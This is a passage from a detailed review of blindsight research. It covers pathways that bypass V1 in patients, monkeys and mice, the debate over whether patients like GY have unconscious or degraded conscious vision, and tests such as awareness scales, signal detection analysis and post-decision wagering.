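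Seven patients with no damage to hMT+/V5 still performed at chance, however, so an intact hMT+/V5 was not enough. The team then tested, at each point in the brain, whether patients with damage there did worse on the stripes, allowing for the overall size of the injury. Patients did worse when the damage included a part of the optic radiation close to hMT+/V5. The optic radiation is the band of fibres that runs from the LGN to the cortex, and this part of it partly overlaps the track of the direct LGN fibres. Presumably hMT+/V5 is of little use without the fibres that feed it.

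Eight patients is a small number. Patients with larger injuries to the occipital lobe also did worse on all three tests, and an injury that reaches hMT+/V5 is likely to be large, so injury size may explain some of the apparent importance of that area. The team tested each patient at only one place in the blind field, so some patients who failed might have succeeded elsewhere.

### Is the ability there at once, or does it have to develop?

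Recordings from healthy monkeys suggest that the routes around V1 don't normally work in a healthy brain, so blindsight may not appear as soon as V1 is lost. Katz, Yu and Krauzlis (2026), in *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input*, recorded from 115 cells in the superior colliculus that responded to pictures. When they silenced the LGN, the average response fell by 98 per cent, from 43 spikes per second to less than one. The cells could still fire, because their bursts before eye movements stayed the same. Silencing V1 also cut the cells' visual responses by 95 per cent in a session where the silenced part of V1 covered the whole area of the picture.

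The colliculus of a healthy monkey thus gets nearly all its visual drive through the LGN and V1, even though it also receives fibres directly from the retina. Yet in monkeys whose V1 was injured months or years earlier, the colliculus does respond to visual stimuli. Katz and colleagues suggest that the brain strengthens or uncovers weak connections after the injury, which would also explain why Takakuwa's monkeys needed the pulvinar only on the damaged side.

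The cortex shows a similar change. When researchers cool V1 to shut it down temporarily, more than 95 per cent of the cells in the neighbouring areas V2 and V3 stop firing. Schmid, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2009), in *Visually Driven Activation in Macaque Areas V2 and V3*, scanned macaques from 1 to 22 months after a permanent injury to V1. Activity in the affected parts of V2 and V3 was about 70 per cent weaker than before the injury and did not change consistently over those months. Cell firing and scanner signals are different measures, but some signal seems to return to the cortex within a month and then stay at about the same level.

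To study behaviour in that early period, Sepe and colleagues removed part of the right V1 in two adult macaques and tested them three to four weeks later, with targets up to 35° from the centre of gaze. The figures below are medians for the parts of the blind field where the monkeys never made a correct eye movement in the uncued task.

| Response to a target in the blind field | Monkey 1, uncued | Monkey 1, cued | Monkey 2, uncued | Monkey 2, cued |
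| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No eye movement | 89% | 38% | 91% | 51% |
| Eye movement in the wrong direction | 10% | 48% | 8% | 46% |
| Correct eye movement | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The cue made the monkeys look somewhere, but they rarely looked in the right place. Kinoshita's monkeys, by contrast, were looking at about 90 per cent of high-contrast targets within roughly two months of losing V1. Sepe and colleagues conclude that some vision without V1 is available early, but that accurate eye movements probably take weeks or months of further adaptation.

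Their evidence for the early vision is weaker than their evidence that accuracy comes later. After the injury, both monkeys made more eye movements even when no target appeared, mostly towards the edge of the blind field, perhaps to check whether they were missing something. The cued task had no trials without a target, so some of the extra eye movements may have been responses to the cue alone. In the uncued task, the monkeys moved their eyes far more often after some targets than on blank trials, but most of those targets were near the edge of the blind field, where a little normal sight may have survived.

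Practice also matters in people. Sepe's team cites a study in which patients tested soon after a stroke could still judge motion in parts of the visual field that perimetry showed to be blind. Patients with older strokes who had not trained this ability had mostly lost it. Some patients who fail blindsight tests years after an injury might therefore have passed them earlier.

### V1 and the hippocampus in mice

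Bhatla, Cheong and colleagues (2026), in *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision*, studied compensation in mice and first had to decide when a mouse lacks conscious vision. Their mice ran on a floating ball to move through a virtual scene. If the only target was in the centre, the mouse earned a reward for running to it. If there was also a target on the left or right, the mouse had to run to that one instead. A mouse that ran to the centre when there was also a target on the right was therefore behaving as if it had not seen the second target.

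After the team removed V1 on the left by suction, 14 of 16 mice behaved this way. When the team then took away the centre target, eight of the 14 "blind" mice ran to the right significantly more accurately, after correcting for how often each mouse ran right when there was no target. The researchers treat the first result as a loss of conscious vision and the second as blindsight.

To check whether the right-hand target had merely become less noticeable, they dimmed it for mice with intact brains until those mice also ran to the centre. When the dim target appeared alone, these mice ran to the right no more often than with a blank screen, unlike the mice without V1. The researchers admit that another way of making the target less noticeable might still reproduce the effect. The test also compares two different displays, and they say that using the same display for both measures would give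 a clearer answer. Because nobody has direct access to a mouse's experience, they call the lost vision only "putatively" conscious.

They then compared permanent damage with temporary silencing. Removing V1 by suction also kills many LGN cells, but the toxin ibotenate can kill V1 cells while leaving most of the LGN alive.

| Treatment on the left side | Time of test | Response to targets on the right |
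| --- | --- | --- |
| V1 removed by suction | 1 or 10 days later | Blind, with blindsight |
| V1 cells killed with ibotenate | 1 or 10 days later | Nearly normal |
| V1 silenced with a drug | 2 hours later | Blind, without blindsight |
| Hippocampal cells killed with ibotenate | 1 or 10 days later | Normal |
| Hippocampus silenced with a drug | 2 hours later | Blind, with blindsight |
| V1 and hippocampal cells both killed | 10 days later | Blind, with blindsight |

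The hippocampus is best known for its role in memory and navigation, and people who lose it do not go blind. Bhatla and colleagues argue that conscious vision in a healthy mouse needs V1 and then the hippocampus, but that the brain compensates after permanent damage to either one. On their account, a mouse stays blind if it loses both, or if the LGN degenerates along with V1, as happens when V1 is removed by suction. They suggest that people who lose V1 may lose conscious vision because their LGN degenerates too.

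The evidence for the hippocampus is suggestive but limited. Of the seven mice that lost both areas, five were blind, and only two of those five showed blindsight. In a mouse, the hippocampus lies between V1 and the LGN, so the drug could have leaked into either, although silencing the hippocampus had a weaker effect than silencing its neighbours. The task also involves navigating to a target, which is one of the functions of the hippocampus.

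### Why a pathway map cannot settle the question of awareness

Silencing a relay shows whether the information a monkey uses passes through it, but not whether the monkey is aware of that information. Cutting off the signal would stop the monkey looking at the spots whether it had faint conscious vision of them or none. The lesion map has the same limitation. Willis and colleagues did not systematically record whether their patients were aware of the stimuli, so the scores they linked to hMT+/V5 and the optic radiation may come from patients with some experience of the stimuli, patients with none, or both.

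Knowing that signals reach hMT+/V5 doesn't explain the lack of awareness either, because that area also responds when people with normal sight consciously watch something move. DB is the clearest example of the problem. He detected the same faint patch about equally well in two sets of trials, but reported awareness on most trials in one set and on none in the other. His injury was the same in both, so a map of his surviving connections could not have predicted the difference.

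A theory of consciousness might explain how a pathway could carry visual signals without awareness. Sepe and colleagues mention the idea that awareness requires signals to pass back and forth between visual areas, and that without V1 they travel only forwards. On that view, a signal that reaches hMT+/V5 by a route around V1 could guide an eye movement without producing any experience. But that conclusion depends on the theory and does not follow from the map of pathways alone, so anyone who uses blindsight as evidence for the theory needs independent grounds for believing that patients experience nothing.

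## What do patients experience in the blind field?

Most experiments on blindsight have measured what patients can do. *Visual experience and blindsight*, a review of methods, describes the remarks about what they experience as scattered and often contradictory. According to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, all or most blindsight patients have described some vague experience connected with the stimuli. Researchers disagree about what sort of experience it is.

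### Seeing movement and nothing else

Riddoch's wartime patients gave the clearest early reports. According to *Unveiling the Riddoch phenomenon*, they quickly noticed an object in the blind field if it swung back and forth, but not if it stayed still. Neurologists now call this the Riddoch phenomenon. Gordon Holmes, the neurologist who helped map V1, dismissed Riddoch's claim, and it attracted little interest for decades.

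Semir Zeki and Dominic ffytche revived the idea through their work with GY, reported in *The Riddoch syndrome* (1998). GY compared a moving stimulus in his blind field to what sighted people notice when they face a window with their eyes closed and wave a hand in front of them. He called it "a black shadow moving on a black background". He told another team that it was like a mouse under a blanket. In a television interview, he said that the motion had no shape, colour or depth.

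Some patients fit Riddoch's description closely. Beyh, Rasche and colleagues (2023), in *Neural patterns of conscious visual awareness in the Riddoch syndrome*, found that the patient ST's ability to judge movement was tightly linked to awareness of it, although ST also had ambiguous experiences and sometimes hallucinated movement. A patient who can judge only the movement he sees has poor vision but no blindsight. GY is more puzzling because he could sometimes judge movement without reporting any experience of it.

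### Type 1 and type 2

In 1995, Weiskrantz, John Barbur and Arash Sahraie tested whether GY was aware of a small spot moving across his blind field. He pressed one of two keys to report its direction, guessing if necessary, then one of two others to report whether he had had any experience of it, however slight. In one series, the spot travelled 20° at 15° per second, and lowering its contrast reduced GY's reports of awareness much more than his accuracy. In another, the experimenters varied the speed, and GY reported no awareness of slow spots but still judged their direction well. Weiskrantz describes awareness as "sharply tuned" because GY reported it only within a narrow range of speeds, distances and contrasts, but could judge direction over a much wider range.

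GY showed type 1 blindsight when he succeeded without reporting any awareness, and type 2 when he succeeded with a feeling that something had happened. Weiskrantz held that the type 2 feeling was not visual and lacked the felt qualities of sight, such as brightness or redness, that philosophers call visual qualia.

Type 2 blindsight differs by definition from the Riddoch phenomenon, in which patients do see movement. In practice, the label depends on how the researcher interprets the patient's words. In 1993, Barbur, Zeki and others scanned GY's brain while he judged which way a bar was moving. They wrote that he "verbally reported seeing movement". In Weiskrantz's account of the same study, GY did not see or sense anything but knew that something had moved and in which direction.

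GY's vocabulary also changed. In 1980 he said that a flashed target looked like a dark shadow, and that a brighter one sometimes looked like a bright flash. Zeki and ffytche later noted that he had first used visual terms and only more recently switched to the word "feeling". By then he had spent many years with researchers who held firm views on the matter, so his choice of words is weak evidence for either side.

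Zeki and ffytche also tested GY's judgements of direction at many contrasts, in blocks of 50 trials. In most blocks, GY either reported no awareness and performed at chance, or reported awareness and did better than chance. In one cluster of blocks, however, he reported no awareness and still did well. This partly agrees with the 1995 results, but makes type 1 blindsight look like the exception. Phillips reports two possible explanations for that cluster. Azzopardi and Cowey thought GY may have got bored or tired and stopped bothering to report awareness, while Kentridge thought he may have been trying to work out what the experimenters expected. GY remarked that for some faint stimuli his awareness score should be "minus one or minus two", so the choice between "aware" and "unaware" evidently left out something he noticed.

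### "See" or "aware"

In 2001 Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth mapped GY's blind field by perimetry, flashing a bright white spot about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. When they asked him to press a button if he saw something, he responded almost only near the centre of gaze and along the vertical midline, as expected from his injury. When they asked him to press it if he was aware of something, he responded to the same stimulus across large parts of the blind field.

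Weiskrantz had reported something similar in 1980 with a patient called EY, who was densely blind when asked what he saw but had an almost full field when asked what he was aware of. EY could reach for a light in his blind field, but said that it looked "like nothing at all."

The light and the injury were the same in both of GY's maps, so the difference must come from how he understood and answered the question. Phillips argues that patients need a stronger signal to say they "see" something than to say they are "aware" of it, and so report seeing less often. But "aware" also covers more kinds of experience, so a person who felt something without seeing it could truthfully answer yes to "aware" and no to "see". *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing* also raises the possibility that patients deny seeing because everyday language has no word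 for what they experience.

### Scales with more than two steps

One remedy is to offer more than two answers. Thomas Ramsøy and Morten Overgaard developed the Perceptual Awareness Scale by briefly showing shapes to healthy people and letting them work out their own categories. The participants settled on four: not seen, weak glimpse, almost clear image and clear image.

Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, tried the scale on GR, a 31-year-old woman who had lost the upper right quarter of her visual field after a bleed in the left occipital lobe. She had to identify a triangle, circle or square and, in the first test, report only whether she had seen it. She reported seeing seven of the 33 shapes shown in her blind area and identified six of them correctly. She also identified 12 of the 26 she reported not seeing, where guessing would give about nine. The team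 counted this as blindsight. When GR repeated the test with the four-step scale, her accuracy rose with the clarity she reported, as it did in her healthy field. The team concluded that she had weak conscious vision, and that when she had only two answers, she had said "seen" only for clear images.

The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Someone guessing at random would get 12 or more of 26 right about one time in eight, so GR may not have had blindsight on the first test. The scale may also measure confidence, not just experience. Its makers explained "almost clear image" as "I think I know what was shown", so a person who is confident of the answer might choose that step whatever they experienced.

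Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, objected that GR had done only 33 trials, spread over 11 places and three durations. They ran a much larger version of the test with SL, a 45-year-old woman who had lost her entire left V1 to a stroke. Each stimulus appeared for 72 milliseconds at the same place in her blind field. On each trial she chose between two answers about one feature, such as red or green. In the first experiment she then said whether she had seen the feature or guessed. In the second she rated the clarity of her visual experience on the four-step scale. The table covers only the stimuli that both experiments used.

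| Feature | Reported "seen" | Accuracy when "guessed" | Reported a glimpse or better | Accuracy with a glimpse or better | Accuracy with no experience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orientation | 1% | 57% | 61% | 53% | 55% |
| Colour | 1% | 60% | 58% | 51% | 50% |
| Light or dark grey | 44% | 61% | 99% | 72% | Too few trials |
| Direction of moving stripes | 2% | 53% | 40% | 48% | 53% |
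| Direction of a moving bar | 10% | 55% | 67% | 51% | 47% |

Averaged over the five tasks, SL reported awareness on 11 per cent of trials in the first experiment and 65 per cent in the second. In the first experiment, her guesses were better than chance for every feature except the moving stripes, which looks like type 1 blindsight. In the second, she beat chance only at telling light grey from dark grey, and only on trials where she reported some experience. Mazzi and colleagues concluded that she had conscious but degraded vision.

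This is a reasonable reading of the results for grey stimuli. SL did well with them in both experiments, and on the finer scale she reported some experience on nearly every trial. It is less convincing for the other four features, because when she used the scale her accuracy was at chance whether or not she reported a glimpse. Without successful guessing on these features, the second experiment cannot show that conscious vision lay behind her successes in the first. Her accuracy for colour fell to chance, perhaps partly because the second experiment also included blank trials and much harder stimuli. Her accuracy for orientation barely changed, from 57 per cent over about 316 guesses in the first experiment to 55 per cent over about 126 trials without experience in the second. A small advantage over chance is harder to detect with fewer trials.

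The two experiments also used different questions. If SL glimpsed a patch but could not tell which way its stripes ran, the accurate answer was "guessed" in the first experiment and "brief glimpse" in the second. The rise from 11 to 65 per cent therefore need not mean that she had become more willing to report the same experience. Nor was she inventing the glimpses, since in the orientation session she reported one on 61 per cent of trials with a stimulus and on only about 1 per cent of blanks. She often knew that something had appeared but could not say anything correct about it, which is nearly the reverse of type 1 blindsight.

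In 2019 Clémentine Garric and colleagues named this reverse pattern "blindsense". They tested eight people who had lost half of the visual field through a stroke, using a scale with a separate step for non-visual experience. Its five answers, listed in *The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022), are in order "I did not see anything", doubt, "I felt something", "I saw something" and seeing clearly enough to identify the stimulus. Four of the patients rated stimuli differently from blanks, even though they could not tell the stimuli apart. According to *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness*, three of those four were also at chance when they had to detect the stimulus.

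This last result is odd, because a patient whose ratings differ between stimuli and blanks could use the feeling behind those ratings to answer the detection question. The patients may have taken that question to be only about sight. Derrien and colleagues call blindsense a debated idea that needs further confirmation.

Phillips reinterpreted the results as degraded conscious vision. Garric, Caetta and colleagues replied in *Making sense of blindsense* (2020), agreeing that two-answer scales hide some of what patients experience but maintaining that the extra steps match that experience better. The scale is not well suited to settling this disagreement because it places "I felt something" just below "I saw something". A patient with a non-visual feeling and one with vision too poor to call seeing would probably choose the same answer.

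### What the eyes give away

Eye measurements may help if patients' reports are unreliable. In *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues (2025) measured pupil size, blinks and microsaccades, the tiny jerks that eyes make even when a person tries to hold them still. Eight patients looked at a central mark while images appeared for three seconds in the sighted or the blind field. They were asked to press a key whenever they noticed a red target, however faintly, and say whether it was a plus sign or an X. The other images needed no response.

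All eight patients reported at least a few experiences in the blind field. The team classed four as aware because they reported something on more than a tenth of trials. Of these four, P7 said images there were "more faded and lacked color", and P2 said he could feel something was there but not where or what it was. On average, the eyes of these four reacted to images in the blind field as they did to images in the sighted field, but more weakly and briefly. The eyes of the other four showed no reaction on average.

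The eye measurements are less useful as a test for awareness. A computer program used them to classify whether each trial had contained an image. For targets in the sighted field it was right 83 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. In the blind field it did no better than chance for either the aware or the unaware patients. It did better for the aware patients than for the unaware ones on images that needed no response, but each group had only four people.

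Two patients also did not fit the pattern. P5 reported only about a dozen experiences, but her blinks and microsaccades changed almost as much for the blind field as for the sighted one, so these reactions can occur in someone who reports little. P8's pupils reacted and he often described seeing images, but he seldom pressed the key, apparently because red looked greyish to him and he did not recognise the targets.

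The most instructive case is P4, who pressed the key for none of the targets in his blind field, although his eyes reacted to them. When the researchers interviewed him, he mentioned sensations of movement, vibration or static noise there, which he thought came at random. They then asked him to press the key whenever he had any sensation in the blind field, whether or not he believed an image had caused it. He responded to 54 per cent of the targets and never pressed when there was no target. He also got 34 of 54 plus-or-X judgements right, better than chance.

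P4 was cautious about the word "see", but his earlier denials also came from not knowing that something he had noticed was related to the screen. He was surprised to learn that it was. Other patients may leave out such sensations for the same reason, both in the clinic and in the laboratory.

### Is the feeling visual?

Researchers who think that type 2 experience is visual, including Zeki, ffytche and Stoerig, accept patients' reports of shadows and flashes as descriptions of what they see. They can also cite comparisons between the two halves of the visual field. In 1999 Antony Morland and colleagues found that GY could match the movement and colour of stimuli across his blind and sighted fields. He could match brightness within the blind field, but not across the two fields. Kronemer and colleagues found something similar in their four aware patients. In the sighted field, pupils shrank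 more for images that were brighter or only looked brighter, but in the blind field they shrank by about the same amount for all the images.

If GY has visual experience, it seems to lack ordinary brightness and may also lack colour, despite the matches. He could name a red or green patch almost perfectly when it appeared suddenly, but not when the experimenters uncovered it slowly. With red and blue, he scored 92 per cent normally but 48 per cent when he opened his eyes after the patch had appeared. Iona Alexander and Cowey concluded that blindsight detects "events" that stand out more or less strongly. DB likewise said that he answered "green" when he had a stronger feeling that something was there, and "red" when he felt nothing.

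DB provides more direct evidence of visual experience. Weiskrantz and colleagues reported in the early 2000s that he saw after-images, which linger once a stimulus has gone, of things he had not seen while they were present. His brain could therefore produce visual experience in his blind field. His reports also suggest that he could tell seeing from not seeing, which makes it harder to dismiss his denials that he saw the stimuli themselves. Phillips instead concludes that DB may no longer be a pure case of blindsight. Cowey remarked that it would be ironic if DB, whose case led to the discovery of blindsight, turned out not to have it.

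Weiskrantz and Kentridge favour the non-visual interpretation. It naturally fits P4, who insisted that he sensed movement in his blind field but had "no vision" there. GY once judged confidently whether striped patterns were flickering, but said he had imagined the flicker, not seen it. Experiences in the blind field may differ in kind, though, and P7's faded, colourless images sound like poor sight.

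Cowey suggested another possibility, that patients learn to infer the presence of a stimulus from bodily cues such as their own eye movements. A flash might make the eyes twitch or start to turn, and the patient would learn to take that sensation as a sign that something had happened. Some of what Kronemer's patients said fits this well. P3 once saw nothing on his blind side but had a feeling that he should look there. P4 described an electric charge running down his finger and said he pressed the button before he could think.

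Stimuli in the blind field changed some patients' pupils, blinks or microsaccades, so the necessary cues exist in those patients. But the measurements don't show that patients feel these changes. P5's eyes reacted strongly, yet she reported only a few shadows and tints and no non-visual sensations. A better test would be to show a patient the same stimulus many times and check whether the feeling occurs mainly on trials when the eyes react, and whether it still occurs when they don't.

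## Is blindsight unconscious seeing, or weak seeing that patients are slow to report?

GY's descriptions of his blind field fit two accounts. He may respond to visual information without experiencing it, or he may have weak, abnormal conscious vision that he is reluctant to call seeing. The second account is the degraded-vision hypothesis. Campion, Latto and Smith favoured it in 1983 because it did not require unconscious sight, and Phillips has since given it its fullest defence. Phillips thinks GY's blind-field vision is conscious but, unlike a faint copy of normal sight, lacks objects, shapes and colours.

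Psychologists argued about a similar question long before blindsight was described. In studies going back to Boris Sidis's in 1898, experimenters showed people things too dim or too distant to make out. The participants said they could see nothing, but they guessed well above chance. Sidis concluded that everyone has a second self that perceives what the waking self misses. By 1960 Charles Eriksen and others had offered a simpler explanation, that people saw the stimuli weakly, well enough to guess above chance but not well enough to say they had seen them.

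### How weak vision can look like blindness

Suppose a patient has a sensitivity (d′) of 2 in the blind field. Measured in standard deviations of the noise, the internal signal averages 0 on blank trials and 2 on stimulus trials, so a neutral criterion is halfway between them, at 1. Now suppose the patient's criterion (c) is 2 units above neutral, at 3. The patient then says "yes" only when the signal exceeds 3, which happens on about 16 per cent of stimulus trials and about one in 740 blank trials. In two-interval forced choice, where the criterion plays no part, the same patient will be right about 92 per cent of the time.

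| Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) | "Yes" to a stimulus | "Yes" to a blank | Right interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 (neutral) | 84% | 16% | 92% |
| 2 | 2 | 16% | 0.1% | 92% |
| 1 | 1.87 (GY's) | 9% | 0.9% | 76% |

The last row combines the criterion that Azzopardi and Cowey measured in GY with an illustrative sensitivity of 1. If half the trials were blank, he would get 54 per cent of yes/no answers right, barely better than chance, but 76 per cent of forced choices. Azzopardi and Cowey judged that a criterion shift of this size could easily make a single ability look like two separate ones.

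The same reasoning applies to guesses about what a stimulus is. If a patient has to say whether a faint line is present and whether it is horizontal or vertical, the signal may be too weak for the patient to say "yes" but still favour one orientation. The patient will then deny that there was a line but correctly report its orientation.

GY's criterion is high, but healthy people are also cautious when they can barely see a stimulus. Phillips plots GY alongside healthy volunteers whom Anders Sand tested with masked stimuli. The volunteers varied a lot, but those with the poorest sensitivity tended to be the most cautious, as expected if they were trying to avoid false alarms. GY is at the extreme of this pattern, but not far outside it.

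The numbers in the table would be the same whether or not the patient experiences the signals that fall below the criterion. Phillips thinks all of the signal is conscious, while his opponents think that some or all of it is not, so he appeals to simplicity. In *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis* (2021), he argues that researchers should start from a model with only conscious perception and give it up only if the evidence requires it. Psychologists already need one conscious signal and a movable criterion to explain ordinary seeing, whereas the usual account of blindsight adds a second, unconscious signal. This is a fair but modest reason to put the burden of proof on those who believe in unconscious sight. Several routes from the eye to the cortex survive the loss of V1, so it would not be a large extra assumption that they carry signals with different properties.

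### One look or two

Azzopardi and Cowey found a way to test whether a single signal lies behind both kinds of answer. In two-interval forced choice, a person effectively subtracts the signal in one interval from the signal in the other. If the stimulus was in the first interval, the difference averages d′, and if it was in the second, the difference averages −d′. These averages are 2d′ apart. The noise grows as well, because subtracting one noisy quantity from another gives a result with √2 times the noise. Dividing 2d′ by √2 gives the rule:

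d′ (two-interval) = √2 × d′ (yes/no)

Someone with a yes/no sensitivity of 2 should therefore have a two-interval sensitivity of about 2.8. Neither measure depends on the criterion, so caution alone cannot change this ratio.

Azzopardi and Cowey (1997), in *Is blindsight like normal, near-threshold vision?*, tested GY and people with normal sight on the same stimulus in both tasks. The results for people with normal sight fit the rule. GY's sensitivity in his blind field was significantly higher in forced choice than the rule predicts, as if he could use some information to choose an interval but not to say "yes".

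*Blindsight Is Unconscious Perception*, by Brogaard and Gatzia, describes how Azzopardi and Cowey repeated the comparison in 1998 with three sets of stimuli. They used the first, a white disc, to measure GY's criterion. To the usual two tasks they added a "yes or guess" task, in which he said "yes" if he saw something and otherwise guessed whether it was there. He was about as unbiased in this task as in forced choice, and cautious only in plain yes/no. For still patterns of black and white stripes, he was more sensitive in forced choice than in yes/no at all four contrasts, from 65 to 95 per cent. For moving bars and moving clusters of dots, his sensitivity was the same in forced choice and yes/no once they had allowed for the rule.

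The degraded-vision hypothesis therefore accounts well for GY's detection of movement, as Azzopardi and Cowey acknowledged, but stationary targets are a problem for it. Brogaard and Gatzia argue that forced choice rules out the hypothesis altogether, because it removes the effect of the criterion. But forced choice shows only that GY's sensitivity is real, which Phillips accepts. The evidence that GY is unaware comes from his answers to a different question, and a criterion does affect those.

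One of Phillips's two replies about still targets is that the √2 rule is less secure than textbooks suggest. The first study to compare the tasks, in 1981, found that their results disagreed, and a 2008 review found little reason to trust the rule in general. *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Michel and Lau's reply to Phillips, argues that some of those failures may come from poor estimates of yes/no sensitivity. The rule also held for GY in his sighted field, and for moving targets in his blind field, so its failure for still targets in the blind field needs a more specific explanation than doubts about the rule in general.

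Phillips's other reply provides one, and it comes from a later paper by Azzopardi and Cowey themselves. The formula for d′ assumes that a person's criterion stays fixed. If it varies from trial to trial, the variation acts as extra noise and makes yes/no sensitivity look lower than it is. Suppose GY's true sensitivity is 2 and his criterion varies with a spread equal to that of the noise. His measured yes/no sensitivity will be 2 ÷ √2, or about 1.4. His forced-choice sensitivity stays at 2.8 because he doesn't need a criterion to compare two intervals. The ratio is now 2 instead of 1.4, so the rule seems to have failed even though there is only one signal. Azzopardi and Cowey found some sign of this in GY's answers, which depended on his previous answers as they would if his criterion were unsteady.

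Phillips still has to explain why GY's criterion would shift for still targets but not for moving ones. He suggests that people keep a criterion steady by drawing on long experience of similar stimuli, and that GY has little such experience because he does not rely on his blind field in daily life. Michel and Lau object that this should apply to moving targets too, and that nobody has shown that patients make more everyday use of movement than of still objects in the blind field. They propose instead that GY is conscious of moving targets and can base his criterion on that experience, but has no experience of still ones to base it on. Phillips admits that his account is speculative, and theirs is too, because each side adjusted its account to fit a result it already knew.

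The same gap between the two tasks appears in monkeys. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, removed V1 on the left side in two macaques, which then had to look at a target in one of two places. In the yes/no version, most trials had no target, and the monkey earned juice on those by keeping its eyes still. The team used each monkey's forced-choice score to work out how often it should find the target in the yes/no version. A score of 90 per cent, for example, means the monkey located the target on 80 per cent of trials and guessed right on half of the rest.

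| Target | Monkey | Forced choice correct | Yes/no hits expected | Yes/no hits observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear, in the blind field | T | 94% | 88% | 51% |
| Clear, in the blind field | A | 92% | 85% | 58% |
| Faint, in the healthy field | T | 83% | 67% | 70% |
| Faint, in the healthy field | A | 91% | 82% | 84% |

Faint targets in the healthy field gave the expected scores, so weak normal vision does not produce the gap. A fuller analysis, in which the team varied how often a target appeared to separate sensitivity from bias, gave the same result. In the blind field, the monkeys leaned towards making an eye movement, which counted as a "yes", so reluctance cannot explain their misses, though an unsteady criterion might. They also made these eye movements to get juice, so a "yes" may be poor evidence of awareness. Yoshida and Isa conclude that the monkeys resemble GY, whose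 visual experience they describe as completely abolished, but whether it is completely abolished is the question at issue.

*Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight*, a 2013 study, used a magnetic pulse to briefly disrupt V1 in healthy people and tested them in both tasks. Their sensitivity did not differ between the tasks once the researchers removed the effect of the criterion. This result supports Campion's team on these temporary cases and makes GY's result with still targets look even more unusual.

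### Choosing where the target is not

A person who sees a target can avoid it as easily as pick it. Persaud and Cowey (2008), in *Blindsight is unlike normal conscious vision*, used this to test GY without asking him what he saw. A striped patch appeared in the upper or lower quarter of one side of his visual field, and he had to name the quarter where it was not. As the contrast rose, he got better at this in his sighted field but worse in his blind field. At high contrast in the blind field, he named the quarter containing the patch on 62 per cent of trials when he was trying to avoid it, and on 64 per cent when he was trying to name it.

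Persaud and Cowey argue that if GY had been conscious of the information, he would have used it to avoid naming the patch's location. Phillips replies that GY may have named the quarter with the stronger signal unless he actually saw the patch, in which case he named the other one. Someone with a very high criterion for "seeing" would almost never reverse his answer, so he would keep naming the patch's location. The gap between 64 and 62 per cent is consistent with GY reversing his answer about one time in fifty.

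Phillips calls this rule natural, but it is odd. A man who sees nothing and is trying to avoid the patch has no obvious reason to name the quarter that gives him the stronger impression. If he consciously sensed any difference, he could name the weaker one. The rule makes more sense if the signal influenced his answer without his noticing, which is close to what Persaud and Cowey believed. But Phillips raises a good question for their view, which is why GY could use unconscious information only to pick the location and not to reject it. GY's choices were fully voluntary and he could take his time over them, so calling the information unconscious does not explain this limit.

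On Phillips's account, GY's errors should fall again once the patch is bright enough to cross his criterion. If the information is instead unconscious and stays so, his errors should keep rising as he gets better at locating the patch.

### Betting on answers

Persaud and Cowey had already tried another way to avoid relying on verbal reports. Persaud, McLeod and Cowey (2007), in *Post-decision wagering objectively measures awareness*, had people bet on each answer after giving it, winning the stake if they were right and losing it if they were wrong. Persaud (2009), in *Post-decision wagering*, reasons that someone who knows an answer is correct will bet high on it. GY often did not bet high, although most of his answers were right. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, in *Betting on Consciousness*, welcomed the method because it does not force people to examine their own awareness, and doing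 so may disturb what the experimenter wants to measure.

Phillips's objection that GY may only have disliked losing does not require GY to be unusual. At GY's accuracy of 70 per cent, a high bet pays on average, but a person who minds losing 2.4 times as much as he enjoys winning would do better, given those preferences, to bet low every time. Dislike of losses on about that scale is common. *Absence of advantageous wagering does not mean that awareness is fully abolished* (2010) argued that the statistical test Persaud's team used could not allow for bets that tracked accuracy partly but not fully. The psychologist Anil Seth raised a more basic objection in *Post-decision wagering measures metacognitive content, not sensory consciousness*. A bet reveals what a person thinks of an answer, so someone could see a faint shape, lack confidence about it, and bet low.

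A 2011 study by Persaud, Lau and others addresses several of these objections and is the strongest piece of evidence against the degraded-vision hypothesis. They weakened the stimuli in GY's sighted field until he could tell them apart only as well as those in his blind field. According to Michel and Lau, he then reported awareness on 43 per cent of trials in the sighted field and 3 per cent in the blind field. He placed high bets equally often in both fields, but in the sighted field they fell mostly on correct answers, while in the blind field they were less closely tied to whether he was correct.

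The equal number of high bets matters because fear of losses or boredom would have made GY bet less on one side of the screen only if these feelings changed with the side. Michel and Lau conclude that GY knew he was generally good at guessing in his blind field but could not tell which guesses were good. They add that years of practice had not taught him to tell them apart, although people learn to use the strange sensations from devices that turn images into touch or sound. They think this suggests that his blind field gives him very little experience to learn from.

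Phillips points out that the best policy in this study, as in the first, needed no insight, since always betting on one's own answers would do at least as well as any other plan. GY's bets in the blind field also appear to have tracked his accuracy better than chance, though less well than in the sighted field. If such tracking is a sign of awareness, GY had some awareness in his blind field. Lau himself had concluded, with Brian Maniscalco, that tracking and awareness need not go together, but in that case poor tracking is only weak evidence that awareness is missing.

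The researchers also scanned GY's brain and found more activity in prefrontal and parietal cortex for the sighted field than for the blind field, even with accuracy matched. Phillips mentions the low activity in GY's left prefrontal cortex as evidence that cannot yet settle the dispute, because it may show a lack of consciousness or only that GY thought less about whether to say he had seen something. The second reading is hard to rule out because GY said "aware" on 43 per cent of trials in one condition and 3 per cent in the other. Similarly, according to a report in Discover, probably only some of the active areas had to do with awareness, and nobody could say which. Even with accuracy matched, the stimuli differed in strength and reached different hemispheres, one of which is missing most of its V1. GY also has a small injury to his right parietal cortex, with unknown effects.

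### What a patient counts as seeing

Weiskrantz thought that matched accuracy alone refuted the idea that blindsight is degraded vision. If GY performs equally well on both sides but is aware on only one, the blind side must lack only awareness. Phillips replies that people can be equally accurate while having very different experiences. A colour-blind driver can always tell that a traffic light means "stop" from its position, and a person who cannot recognise shapes can always tell from its colour.

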